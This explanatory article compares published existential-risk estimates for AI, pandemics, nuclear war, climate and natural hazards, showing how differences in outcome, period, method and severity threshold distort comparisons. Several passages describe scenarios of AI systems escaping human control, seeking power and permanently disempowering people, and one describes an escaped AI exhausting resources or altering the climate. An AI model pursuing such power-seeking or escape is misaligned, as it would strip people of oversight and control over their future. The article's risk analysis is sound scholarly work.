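# Comparing existential-risk probabilities across technologies

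## What the probabilities state and where they come from

Existential-risk probabilities are estimates of how likely a particular technology or natural process is to cause human extinction or permanently destroy humanity's long-term prospects. Philosophers, scientists and forecasters have published such estimates for artificial intelligence, engineered pandemics, nuclear war, climate change, asteroids and supervolcanoes. The estimates matter mainly for deciding how to divide money and talent among these dangers. An estimate of 10% for AI can be read as a hundred times the risk of nuclear war at 0.1% only if both figures cover the same kind of event, over the same years, with the same rule for deciding what caused it. Published estimates often differ in these respects, and the percentages alone don't show the differences.

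### An assumption that became an estimate

In his 2006 review of the economics of climate change for the British government, the economist Nicholas Stern assumed a 0.1% annual chance of human extinction. He used it to decide how much weight to give costs and benefits that fall on people in the far future. Stern refused to give those people less weight merely for living later, but he applied a small discount because a meteorite or a devastating nuclear war might end humanity before they are born. Leaving aside a separate adjustment for later people being richer, a benefit *t* years away then counts for 0.999^*t* of the same benefit today, which is about 90% after a century and 37% after a thousand years.

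Ten years after the Stern Review, Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues (2016), researchers at Oxford's Global Priorities Project and Future of Humanity Institute, wrote in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* that the review had "suggested" a 0.1% chance of human extinction each year. In *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events*, the risk-communication writer Peter Sandman (2016) called "suggested" technically accurate but misleading, because Stern's figure was purely hypothetical. A full-page pull-quote in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* called the figure an "estimate" and added that, if it was right, an extinction event is over five times likelier than a car crash to kill the average person. On 29 April 2016, Robinson Meyer built an article in *The Atlantic* around that comparison but left out the condition that the estimate be correct.

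A constant annual rate *r* gives a probability of 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n* over *n* years, so 0.1% a year comes to 1 − 0.999^100, or 9.5%, over a century. Extinction kills everyone, so each person's chance of dying that way in a given year is also 0.1%. About one American in 9,395 dies in a car crash each year, or 0.011%, which is roughly a ninth of the extinction figure. (Some retellings got the arithmetic wrong. Geier (2016), writing for *Fortune*, converted a lifetime risk of 1 in 120 to 1.2% instead of 0.83%.) The division is correct, but the result has no value as evidence, because the crash figure is based on a count of deaths and the extinction figure is a number that Stern chose for a model.

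A critic on Tumblr made this point soon after the *Atlantic* article. The report's authors replied in a post titled "Errata". By Sandman's account, they conceded there that 0.1% was a modelling assumption and that they should have been clearer about it. They also got *The Atlantic* to change its text, but the magazine's correction note gave the assumption as a .01 chance per year, which is ten times too high.

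The correction spread less widely than the claim. *The end is nigh!* (Cook, 2016) reported both the claim and the authors' retreat from it. *Apocalypse soon?*, in the Irish Times, printed the car-crash comparison, an annual range of 0.1% to 0.2%, and a century total of 9.5%, which matches the bottom of that range; the top gives 18%. *Global Catastrophe, Even Human Extinction, Isn't All That Unlikely*, on Slashdot, attached the 0.1% to climate change or an accidental nuclear war, though Stern's own examples were a meteorite and a nuclear war. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a later post on the forum of the effective altruism movement (which tries to direct money and careers to where they do most good), again describes Stern as "estimating" the number. It also takes the calculation further than most people have, showing that at 0.1% a year humanity has less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving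 10,000 years. Its writer finds the survival figure for one century plausible and those for longer spans much too low, which is roughly what one should expect, because Stern picked the rate for discounting and never meant it as a forecast.

Sandman thinks such slips are common, and gives an example from public health. In 2004 Marty Meltzer, an economist at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), ran a set of assumptions about a not very severe influenza pandemic through his software and got 2 to 7.4 million deaths. The press widely reported this as the number of people the CDC "predicted" would die of bird flu.

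### Extinction, existential catastrophe, global catastrophe

The 2016 comparison also mixed two different events. Stern's rate was for human extinction, while Cotton-Barratt and colleagues were writing mostly about disasters that kill at least a tenth of the world's population. Sandman points out that this made their claim more cautious, if anything, because if the chance of killing everyone were really 0.1% a year, the chance of killing at least a tenth would have to be higher. But a high probability of the smaller disaster sets only an upper limit on the probability of extinction, which could be anywhere below that limit.

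Writers in the field use three main terms for the event, or outcome, that a probability is about.

Extinction is the end of the human species. Some forecasters also count a fall below 5,000 living people as extinction, because they need a question that somebody could settle in practice.

An existential catastrophe is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. It could be extinction, a collapse from which the survivors never recover, a permanent totalitarian order, or a world in which people have lost control of their future for good. Because the loss must be permanent, a war that killed most people would not qualify if the survivors eventually rebuilt. A regime that nobody could ever end might qualify even if it killed relatively few people. Since extinction is only one kind of existential catastrophe, the probability of existential catastrophe cannot be lower than the probability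 of extinction.

A global catastrophe is a disaster above some stated death toll, but the threshold varies widely between definitions. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review from the University of Cambridge, cites a definition by Bostrom and Ćirković that starts at 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and another by the Global Challenges Foundation that starts at the death of 10% of humanity. Today that would be about 800 million people, 80 times the first death toll. The 1918 influenza killed between 17 and 100 million people, or 1% to 5% of the world, according to the estimates ÓhÉigeartaigh collects, so it meets the first definition but falls well short of the second. Forecasters now most often use a threshold of 10% of humanity dying within five years.

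### Frequency, belief and conditions

Two people can estimate the probability of the same outcome and still mean different things by "probability". *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) describes the two main notions. A frequentist probability is based on how often something has happened. For example, the probability of dying in a car accident is the number of car deaths divided by the population. A Bayesian probability is a degree of belief. A person starts with a prior, the probability they would give before looking at the evidence, and revises it by a fixed rule (Bayes' theorem) as evidence comes in.

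Frequencies are available for some hazards, such as asteroid impacts and eruptions, but even these are based on sparse data. Beard and colleagues take the case of an asteroid strike with a true probability of 0.004 a year. A hundred years of records would have about a 67% chance of containing no strikes, and someone relying on that record alone would conclude that the danger was small or absent. There is no record of AI or an engineered pathogen killing everyone, so a probability for either is a degree of belief. Because the evidence is sparse, it stays close to the person's prior. Such a number still has meaning, but comparing it with a car-crash statistic means comparing someone's judgement with a count of events.

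Many published figures are also conditional, meaning that they give the probability of one event if another has happened. Beard and colleagues describe an estimate by Martin Hellman, who multiplied the probabilities of four events in a chain that starts with a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis and ends in nuclear war. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four steps had a 30% chance once the previous one had happened. The whole chain would have a probability of 0.3^4, or about 0.8%. A journalist who quoted only the last step would report 30%, which is a real figure from the calculation but assumes that the first three events have happened.

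When several people give conditional probabilities, the combined estimate can also depend on whether their answers are multiplied before or after taking the median. For example, three experts might each estimate the probability that someone builds superintelligent AI, and the probability that it kills everyone if built. The first says 90% and 1%, the second 50% and 10%, and the third 5% and 50%. Multiplying the two median answers gives 5%, but the experts' own overall probabilities are 0.9%, 5% and 2.5%, with a median of 2.5%. Beard and colleagues warn that this gap can be substantial in real surveys.

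### What a complete estimate has to state

A probability is ready for comparison once a reader knows six things about it. Together they make up the framework of the estimate.

- The outcome. "Doom", "catastrophe" and "wiping us out" could each mean any of the three events above.
- The period within which the outcome must occur, with a start date as well as an end date. "By 2100" was a span of 92 years in 2008 and is 74 years now.
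- Assumptions about the future, above all how hard people will work to prevent the disaster. Beard and colleagues read estimates as assuming that people go on mitigating a risk about as much as they did when somebody assessed it. They suspect that this usually overstates the danger, with the caveat that economic growth can also leave global systems more fragile.
- The attribution rule, which decides where a disaster with several causes goes. If a terrorist uses an AI system to design a virus, the deaths could count under AI, under pandemics or under both.
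- The pathways covered, meaning the sequences of events that lead from the risk source to the outcome. ÓhÉigeartaigh lists three for AI: people use it to wage more destructive war, it speeds up dangerous science elsewhere, or a highly capable system escapes human control. An estimate for the third alone leaves out two routes that another person's "AI risk" may include.
- The method. The number may come from a historical record, a model, a survey, one person's reflection, or (as with Stern) a modelling convenience.

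The outcome and period of Stern's 0.1% were clear enough, but people repeated the figure without its method, and that omission alone led to a false headline. Most figures in circulation are missing more than one item on the list.

### The sources that set several risks side by side

Writers who compare technologies often rely on a handful of sources that give figures for many risks at once. The great advantage of these sources is that, within each one, the same person or group estimated every risk under the same instructions. But each source has its own framework.

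The oldest estimates still in wide use come from a survey taken at a conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford on 17–20 July 2008. According to the abstract of Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's report, the survey was informal, and participants gave their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. An archived copy of Wikipedia's article *Global catastrophic risk* reproduces the answers for human extinction: 19% overall, 5% each for superintelligent AI and for weapons made with molecular nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom), 4% for all wars, 2% for an engineered pandemic, 1% for nuclear war, 0.5% for a nanotechnology accident, 0.05% for a natural pandemic, and 0.03% for nuclear terrorism.

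The rows in that list overlap, since "all wars" presumably includes nuclear war. The list also reflects the concerns of 2008. Nanotechnology tied for first place, and climate change had no row. ÓhÉigeartaigh's 2025 review gives climate change its own section and mentions atomically precise manufacturing only briefly, among technologies that nobody has yet developed. Sandberg and Bostrom asked readers to treat the results with caution and named several biases that could have affected the answers. The respondents had also chosen to spend four days at a conference on catastrophe, so they weren't a random sample even of experts.

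#### Ord's table

The most quoted figures come from *The Precipice* (2020), by the philosopher Toby Ord, then at the Future of Humanity Institute. They are probabilities of existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. Ord counts a disaster with delayed effects, such as climate change, if its point of no return falls within the century.

| Risk source | Ord's estimate | As a percentage |
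|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.0000001% |
| Total natural risk | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| "Naturally" arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
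| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Unaligned artificial intelligence | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Other anthropogenic risks | 1 in 50 | 2% |
| Total anthropogenic risk | 1 in 6 | 17% |
| Total existential risk | 1 in 6 | 17% |

These probabilities are all Ord's own degrees of belief. He consulted records and models where they existed, but there were none for the largest risks in the table. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a forum post about the table, quotes his aim to "show the right order of magnitude, rather than a more precise probability". He adds that any entry could easily be three times too high or too low. With that much uncertainty, 1 in 10 for AI and 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics are barely distinguishable, though 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 are still far apart. The post also raises the concern that people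 will anchor on the numbers anyway, and the way others have quoted them since suggests the concern was fair.

The row labels determine what each estimate covers. "Unaligned" AI is AI whose goals differ from those of the people it was meant to serve, so the row includes AI escaping human control but not AI used as an instrument of war. Ord classifies pandemics that arise without human design as anthropogenic risks and puts quotation marks around "naturally". ÓhÉigeartaigh classifies them the same way because their spread depends so much on how people live and mix. Ord's total for natural risk therefore includes no disease, and comparing it with someone else's "natural risk" could easily mislead a reader.

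Ord's public list of mistakes in the book, *Errata*, includes one about eruptions on the scale of Toba, the Indonesian supervolcano that erupted some 74,000 years ago. The main text gave their frequency as one in 80,000 years, while an endnote gave the correct figure of one in 800,000. The correction lowers the chance of such an eruption in a century from about 1 in 800 to about 1 in 8,000. That is close to the 1 in 10,000 that the table gives for an existential catastrophe from one. Taken as exact, the two numbers would imply that most such eruptions cause an existential catastrophe, but this part of the table cannot support distinctions finer than a factor of ten.

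In *The Precipice Revisited*, almost four years after publishing *The Precipice*, Ord reassessed the risks from climate change, nuclear weapons, pandemics and AI. He judged that climate risk had fallen, because projected emissions were lower and scientists had narrowed the range for how strongly the climate responds to them. He judged that nuclear risk had risen, because of heightened tension, a possible new arms race and a collapse in funding for work to reduce the danger. For pandemics and AI, he saw changes in both directions. COVID-19 had exposed weaknesses but also sped up vaccine development, and the leading AI systems had shifted from agents that learn by trial and reward to language models. Ord's earlier estimates of 1 in 1,000 for both nuclear war and climate change don't reflect this reassessment.

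#### A tournament and a chain of questions

Ord's table gives one man's judgement, whereas the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was designed to collect comparable judgements from many people and make them argue. It ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, who were either specialists in AI, biological, nuclear and other risks or superforecasters, people with a measured record of accurate forecasts on questions that resolve within a couple of years. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the tournament, reports that participants forecast the chance of a global catastrophe (10% of humanity dead within five years) and of extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) from each source. They also answered dozens of shorter-run questions that would resolve in 2024, 2030 and 2050. They worked partly in teams and wrote out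 their reasons. Because forecasts for 2100 can't be checked for decades, the institute paid bonuses to participants who both persuaded others and accurately predicted what others would forecast.

Few participants changed their minds. In the comments below the announcement, some blame the format, which used written threads, teams of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, and replies that could take more than a week. One commenter notes that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Another quotes the report's figures showing that about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, whose members already took these risks seriously. The gap between the groups' median estimates for extinction by 2100 (6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters) may therefore be partly due to recruitment as well as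 expertise.

The organisers found that people who gave high figures for AI tended to give high figures for pathogens and nuclear weapons too. If a general disposition to worry pushes up all of a person's answers together, the ratio between two of that person's answers is more trustworthy than either answer alone, and a ratio between two different people's answers is less so. But sources disagree even on the order of the risks. A commenter reports that the median superforecaster put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 0.074% from nuclear war and 0.01% from engineered pathogens, which makes the figure for nuclear war about seven times as high. Ord puts the risk from engineered pandemics at about 33 times the risk from nuclear war. His estimates cover a broader outcome than extinction, but that should if anything raise the relative risk of nuclear war, which could more easily cause permanent ruin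 than kill everyone. Adjusting for the different definitions is therefore unlikely to remove the disagreement.

The institute circulated the results in 2023 as a working paper of more than 700 pages. The version to cite now is the 2025 article in the *International Journal of Forecasting*, whose new title begins "Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk".

Metaculus, a website where anyone can register forecasts, uses a chain of conditional questions in its Ragnarök series on global catastrophe. Forecasters first estimate the probability that the world's population will fall by at least 10% within some five-year span before 2100. They then estimate the probability that, if this happens, the principal cause will be AI, a biological agent, nuclear war, climate change or something else. Finally, they estimate the probability that a catastrophe from a given cause would reduce the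 population by at least 95%. A reader can multiply these three probabilities to get a figure for one technology. With invented numbers, a 20% chance of catastrophe, a 30% chance that AI is the cause and a 40% chance that such a catastrophe reaches the 95% threshold give 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4, or 2.4%.

The word "principal" means that each disaster is attributed to only one cause, which Ord's row labels do not clearly do. One weakness of the chain is that different people may answer at each link. The last link, a loss of 95%, is also well short of extinction, since it would leave some 400 million people alive.

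#### Reviews of other people's figures

Beard, Rowe and Fox produced no new probabilities. They collected 67 quantified claims about 13 kinds of hazard from the literature and sorted them by method, ranging from extrapolation of past records to models, surveys and individual opinions. They judged each method on its rigour, its handling of uncertainty, how easily a small research group could use it, and how useful its results are. Their collection is the best guide to where such numbers come from, but it is poorly suited to comparing one number with another because it defines existential risk very broadly. They note that some claims are about extinction, some about civilisational collapse or a lesser catastrophe, and some about events of no stated severity. They also include Stern's figure, which they class as an individual opinion given without clear reasoning, and note that his purpose was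 to set a discount rate.

A 2022 US law required an assessment of global catastrophic risk. RAND (2024) carried it out for the federal government, covering AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, asteroids and supervolcanoes.

ÓhÉigeartaigh's Cambridge review assesses how likely each of several hazards is to cause human extinction. The firmest numbers are for natural hazards. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used the long survival of the genus *Homo* to derive an upper bound of 1 in 870,000 per year, or about 1 in 8,700 per century, which is close to Ord's total for natural risks. Seth Baum objects that early humans did not depend on fragile global systems, so their survival may make our own chances look better than they are. For hazards that people create, the review mostly records doubt about whether extinction would follow at all. One team's model suggests that a nuclear war between Russia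 and the United States might kill over five billion people through cold and famine, while another team predicts far less soot and milder effects. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks such a war is unlikely to cause extinction directly in either case. He reaches the same conclusion about climate change and environmental damage, though they could make civilisation much less able to withstand other shocks.

Specialists disagree about engineered pathogens. Millett and Snyder-Beattie called the likelihood of full extinction "extremely low", while Ord gave a probability of 1 in 30. For AI, ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or an equally bad outcome. The 38% to 51% range is the share of respondents, not the probability of such an outcome.

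In the review, the newest survey of the whole field, ÓhÉigeartaigh gives no overall probability of his own. He cites Ord's 1 in 6 and the 19% from the Oxford conference, and remarks that they are similar. The 19% comes from a set of best guesses made in 2008. He also notes that David Thorstad has criticised Ord's figures for climate change and engineered pandemics as too high.

The remark about similarity compares estimates of different outcomes. The 19% is for extinction before 2100, while Ord's 1 in 6 is for existential catastrophe, which also includes futures in which billions of people are still alive but live under a permanent tyranny or after a collapse from which they never recover. Early in the review, ÓhÉigeartaigh says that he will treat existential risk and extinction risk as interchangeable, and he later describes Ord's 1 in 10 for AI as a likelihood of extinction, although that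 figure is also for existential catastrophe.

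## Match the outcomes being counted

Confusing extinction with a wider class of disaster can change which of two risks comes out larger, even when the same people made every estimate. The table shows an example from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It lists the superforecasters' median forecasts for 2100, as reported by Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, for catastrophe (the loss of more than 10% of humanity within five years) and extinction (a fall below 5,000 people). The last column divides the extinction figure by the catastrophe figure.

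| Risk source | Global catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Extinction ÷ catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 0.019 |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 0.18 |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.0018 |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 0.013 |
| Natural hazards other than pathogens | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 0.086 |

Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to cause a global catastrophe, and AI about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. Two newspapers could print opposite headlines about which danger these forecasters consider greater, and both would have the numbers right. Natural pathogens move even further, from third place for catastrophe to last for extinction. (The pathogen rows come from a one-off survey after the tournament, because the funders worried that asking in the main event might spread dangerous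 information.)

The specialists' ranking doesn't reverse, since AI comes first for both outcomes, but its lead is larger for extinction. AI specialists gave AI a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe and a 3% chance of causing extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute puts the nuclear specialists' medians for nuclear weapons at 8% and 0.55%, so AI's figure is 1.5 times as high for catastrophe and 5.5 times as high for extinction. This comparison is weaker than the superforecasters' because about 30 people answered for AI and a different 13 for nuclear weapons. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters, most of all about AI in the long run. Short-term accuracy doesn't settle which group to follow, because the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy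 in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups equally accurate overall on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025.

### Why a ratio from one risk fails for another

Estimating one technology's extinction risk with another's ratio of extinction to catastrophe can miss the forecasters' own figure by a factor of about ten, even when the ratio comes from a technology that people have studied for much longer, such as nuclear weapons. For a reader who has the superforecasters' 2.13% for AI catastrophe but no figure for AI extinction, multiplying by the nuclear ratio (0.0185 before rounding) gives about 0.04%, roughly a tenth of the 0.38% that the same forecasters stated. Applying the AI ratio to nuclear catastrophe gives 0.7% for nuclear extinction, nearly ten times the stated 0.074%.

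Dividing a forecaster's probability of extinction by their probability of catastrophe gives the conditional probability that a disaster which kills a tenth of humanity also takes the population below 5,000. This works because extinction by 2100 practically requires the smaller disaster. If the world never lost as much as 10% of its people in any five-year span, at least 0.9^16 of them, or about 18.5%, would remain after sixteen spans (80 years). That is about 1.5 billion people.

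The forecasters' written arguments explain some of the difference between the two technologies. On extinction, they noted that a nuclear war between great powers would mostly strike the Northern Hemisphere and would be unlikely to target the Arctic tundra or isolated Pacific islands. The main threat to people there would be nuclear winter, a cooling of the climate caused by soot from burning cities. Some forecasters thought that even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic winter, while others doubted that a global war would. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the median forecasts reflect this dispute. The nuclear specialists' median for catastrophe is twice the superforecasters', but their median for extinction is more than seven times as high, so the groups may disagree more about nuclear winter than about the chance of war.

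Many forecasters found it hard to see how AI could kill everyone either. One team noted that about ten thousand people are believed to live in uncontacted tribes, and others thought an AI system would gain little by hunting such people down. But some teams described how AI systems might cause extinction without hunting anyone, by using up resources that people need to survive or by altering the environment (cooling the planet, for instance) until nobody could live in it. A nuclear war ends when the weapons run out, whereas an AI system that had escaped control could go on affecting the survivors for decades. This is a reason to expect a higher ratio for AI, though we can't infer from it how much higher.

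It is also a reason for caution about calculations that treat the step from collapse to extinction alike for every technology. *Probability of extinction for various types of catastrophes*, a calculation posted on a forum, starts from Metaculus forecasts of whether particular technologies will reduce the population by 10% or 95%. It then applies guesses by the researcher Luisa Rodriguez about how likely a collapse of civilisation is to lead to extinction. Guesses about whether survivors could feed themselves and rebuild are useful for nuclear war, but less so if whatever caused the collapse is still active and more capable than the survivors.

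#### What a ratio of medians leaves out

The ratios in the table are only rough guides to what forecasters believe, because dividing medians can mislead in the same way as multiplying them. For example, three forecasters might give probabilities of catastrophe and extinction of 1% and 0.5%, 4% and 0.02%, and 10% and 0.1%. The median for extinction divided by the median for catastrophe is 0.025, but the median of the forecasters' own ratios is 0.01. A better estimate would require each forecaster's pair of answers.

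The ratio varies widely among other groups. For AI, it was 0.25 among the tournament's AI specialists but only 0.05 among the 16 superforecasters who best predicted other participants' answers. Hadshar also lists Metaculus forecasts of 3.99% for an AI failure that reduces the population by more than 10% and 1.9% for one that reduces it by more than 95%. That gives a ratio of 0.48, although a 95% loss is still well short of extinction. In the 2008 Oxford conference survey, the figure for superintelligent AI was 5% both for killing a billion people and for extinction, a ratio of 1. The respondents apparently thought that an AI able to kill a billion people would kill everyone.

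For nuclear weapons, the ratio was 0.07 among the nuclear specialists, about 0.1 among the tournament's general experts on existential risk, and 0.2 in a separate survey of 478 members of the public. So both conditional probabilities are uncertain by a factor of ten or more, and their ranges overlap. But most of the groups that answered about both technologies gave a clearly higher ratio for AI.

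### Losing control without dying

Death counts miss some of what people fear from AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes extinction, irreversible collapse, and permanent disempowerment, in which people lose all meaningful influence over the long-term future and any realistic way to regain it. Disempowerment could happen while people remain alive and even prosperous, and it need not begin with a disaster. For example, governments and companies might hand decisions to AI systems one by one until nobody could reverse the arrangement.

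Sienicki and Sienicki argue that extinction and disempowerment need separate arguments. Evidence that AI could cause severe disruption doesn't show that the disruption would spread worldwide, that attempts to stop it would fail, or that no group of people anywhere would survive. An argument for disempowerment doesn't have to show mass deaths, but it has to explain why people would lose every means of regaining power. A high probability of either outcome therefore gives little information about the probability of the other.

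Disempowerment is prominent in AI estimates and hardly appears in others because it requires something that can take over decision-making. An asteroid, a virus or a nuclear explosion can kill people and destroy institutions, but it cannot govern the survivors. Nuclear war or climate change could lead to a permanent tyranny only through a further chain of political events, though an estimate of existential catastrophe should still include that possibility. With AI, loss of control is one of the main scenarios.

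Sources can define "catastrophic" differently. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) call a risk catastrophic when it *affects* about 10% of the world's population and humanity can eventually recover. Their examples for AI include mass unemployment and the surveillance of hundreds of millions of people. The tournament used the same 10% threshold but counted deaths, so a surveillance state that killed nobody would be catastrophic only under Grey and Segerie's definition.

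This difference also affects comparisons between the tournament and Ord's table. Hadshar's post says that Ord and the superforecasters agree on the ratios between risks, though not on their absolute size. That is about right for the ratio of nuclear war to natural hazards, but not for the ratio of AI to nuclear war, which is 100 to 1 for Ord and about 5 to 1 for the superforecasters. Ord's figures include permanent disempowerment, which should account for part of the gap, but most of it is probably real disagreement. Definitions alone could explain the gap only if about 95% of Ord's AI risk left survivors and all of his nuclear risk was extinction. If some of the nuclear risk is also collapse with survivors, as seems likely, the share of AI risk that leaves survivors would have to be even higher.

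### What "p(doom)" counts

Public figures usually state AI risk as a "p(doom)", a shorthand that spread from online forums and AI researchers to the press in 2023. Each of them decides what doom is. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal for a global halt, cites several of the best-known figures as evidence of concern about misaligned AI, and the exact wordings differ:

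- Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gave 10–25% for something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". That could mean extinction, but a disaster that civilisation eventually recovered from might also qualify.
- Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, gave 20% for AI turning out "catastrophic". His reasoning included the possibility of people turning the technology against humanity, so his figure isn't limited to misaligned AI.
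- A 2023 survey of AI researchers asked about an outcome that is "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)", on the condition that somebody develops AI able to outperform people at every task. The "e.g." makes extinction one example of the outcome.

Another question in the 2023 survey asked for the chance that AI causes extinction or a similarly severe and permanent disempowerment within a century. The median answer was 5% and the mean 14.4%. One person can also give different probabilities for different outcomes. The AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about a 20% chance of an AI takeover, so anyone quoting his "p(doom)" has to choose between the two.

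More careful estimates can cause the same confusion. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of four steps by 2070: that advanced AI systems that can plan and act become feasible (65%), that people have strong incentives to deploy them (80%), that systems which don't seek power are much harder to build than superficially attractive ones that do (40%), and that some deployed systems then seek power in ways that cause, say, more than a trillion dollars of damage (65%). The product is 13.5%. Hadshar's post lists it, rounded to 14%, beside forecasts that AI will kill a tenth of humanity, with a footnote explaining the difference. Someone who copied the 14% without the footnote would mistake a probability of financial damage for a probability of 800 million deaths. Carlsmith's estimate for existential catastrophe was 5%.

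*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) mixes different outcomes when choosing realistic values for the risk from AI. It reports Ord's 1 in 6 as the probability of human extinction by 2100, with about 10 percentage points from AI, although Ord was estimating existential catastrophe over a hundred years. Beside this it gives a Metaculus figure of 5% for extinction "or almost extinction", with about 3 points from AI. Nobody knows how much of Ord's 10% covers catastrophes that leave people alive, so these figures cannot support the conclusion a reader would draw, that Ord thinks extinction by AI is about three times as likely as Metaculus forecasters do.

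### Probability depends on a severity threshold

Beard and colleagues' review of existential-risk estimates defined the risk from a threat as its probability multiplied by its expected severity, but deliberately examined only methods for estimating the probability. That is enough, they wrote, if one holds the severity of every threat constant at human extinction, but severity is not constant across the figures they had collected.

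Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, replied in 2020 that probability and severity can't be separated in this way. An existential catastrophe is an event above some minimum severity, whether one sets that minimum at extinction or at the collapse of civilisation. Its probability is therefore already a statement about severity. Baum splits it in two:

P(existential catastrophe) = P₁ × P₂

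P₁ is the probability of the initial event, such as a nuclear war. P₂ is the probability that the event, if it happens, is at least as severe as the threshold. To find P₂, an analyst has to estimate the probability of each level of harm and add up the probabilities of those at or above the threshold. Most of this work concerns how survivors would cope, which an expert on the causes of war may know little about.

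In an invented example, nuclear war has a 10% chance of happening. If it happens, it has a 40% chance of killing at least a tenth of humanity, a 5% chance of killing at least 90%, and a 1% chance of killing at least 99%. The probability of "nuclear catastrophe" is then 4%, 0.5% or 0.1%, depending on the threshold, and people who agree on all these numbers could publish any of the three. For unrecoverable collapse, the threshold is uncertain. Someone who thinks a collapse is equally likely to become permanent at 90% or at 99% dead should average the 5% and 1% chances and use 3% for P₂, which gives a 0.3% probability of unrecoverable collapse from nuclear war.

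Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) broadly agree with Baum in their reply to him, *Existential Risk Assessment*. Their main reservation about terminology is that "existential catastrophe" has both normative and non-normative senses. Someone could check whether there are "fewer than 5,000 people alive" by counting, but "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential" also involves a judgement about which futures are worth having. Beard, Rowe and Fox add that which kinds of claim are appropriate depends on the context of the estimate.

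This complicates Baum's formula, because P₂ needs a threshold and people with different values will set it differently. *Democratising Risk*, a critique of the field, argues that defining existential risk by lost value ties it to the values of one particular group, and that researchers should study the disasters separately from the ethics of extinction. Counting deaths or survivors would do this, but it would miss some outcomes that people would survive and that worry analysts at least as much as extinction. For this reason, *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, by the philosopher Hilary Greaves, rejects defining the term simply as human extinction, though it accepts that extinction is a useful concept in its own right. Whichever definition one prefers, Baum is right that a published probability without a threshold is too incomplete to compare with others.

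### Are all existential catastrophes equally bad?

If every existential catastrophe were equally bad, we could compare the probabilities of existential catastrophe directly, without separating extinction from collapse or disempowerment. *Total existential risk*, a reference entry on the effective altruism movement's forum, defends roughly this assumption on the grounds that a future in which humanity fulfils its potential would be so good that the differences between failures hardly matter. For example, if the best future is worth 1,000 units and extinction 0, a permanent collapse might be worth 5 or −5, and the loss is about 1,000 in each case.

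The arithmetic is sound, but it depends on two judgements. The first is that most of what matters lies in the far future. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today would see extinction, which kills eight billion people, as very different from a comfortable disempowerment that kills none. The second is that every existential catastrophe destroys nearly all of humanity's potential. That is plausible for a ruined world, but less obvious for one in which people live well under AI systems they can't control. If such a future kept 300 of the 1,000 units, treating it as equal to extinction would overstate the loss by about 40%. That error would matter little if one risk were a hundred times as likely as the other, but it could change which risk ranks as worse if their probabilities were 3% and 4%.

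The entry has two exceptions, and both can be much larger. The first is a "hellish" catastrophe, which creates suffering on an astronomical scale as well as destroying potential. Grey and Segerie treat such outcomes as a special class of existential risk, and one of their examples is a future with trillions of artificial minds that can suffer. If such a future were worth −10,000 units, a 0.1% chance of it would weigh more than a 1% chance of extinction, so adding the two probabilities would hide most of what was at stake.

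The second exception, from Ord, concerns risks that are more likely in worlds with high potential, and AI is the obvious example. Suppose a world without advanced AI could achieve 400 units of value and has a 5% chance of existential catastrophe, while a world with it could achieve 1,000 and has a 15% chance, and that catastrophe is worth nothing. The world with AI has three times the existential risk, but it also has the higher expected value, 850 units against 380. Each percentage point of risk reduces expected value by 10 units in the world with AI and by 4 in the world without it, so equal probabilities no longer represent equal losses.

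The assumption covers only existential disasters, not global catastrophes from which humanity recovers, so it can't justify ranking a 4% chance of losing a tenth of humanity as worse than a 3% chance of extinction.

### Restating two figures at one outcome

A reader with two figures for different outcomes should restate both as probabilities of the strictest outcome that both definitions cover, which is usually extinction. A figure for a broader outcome, such as catastrophe, sets an upper limit on the probability of extinction. An extinction figure sets no upper limit on the probability of catastrophe, because catastrophe includes disasters that the figure doesn't cover.

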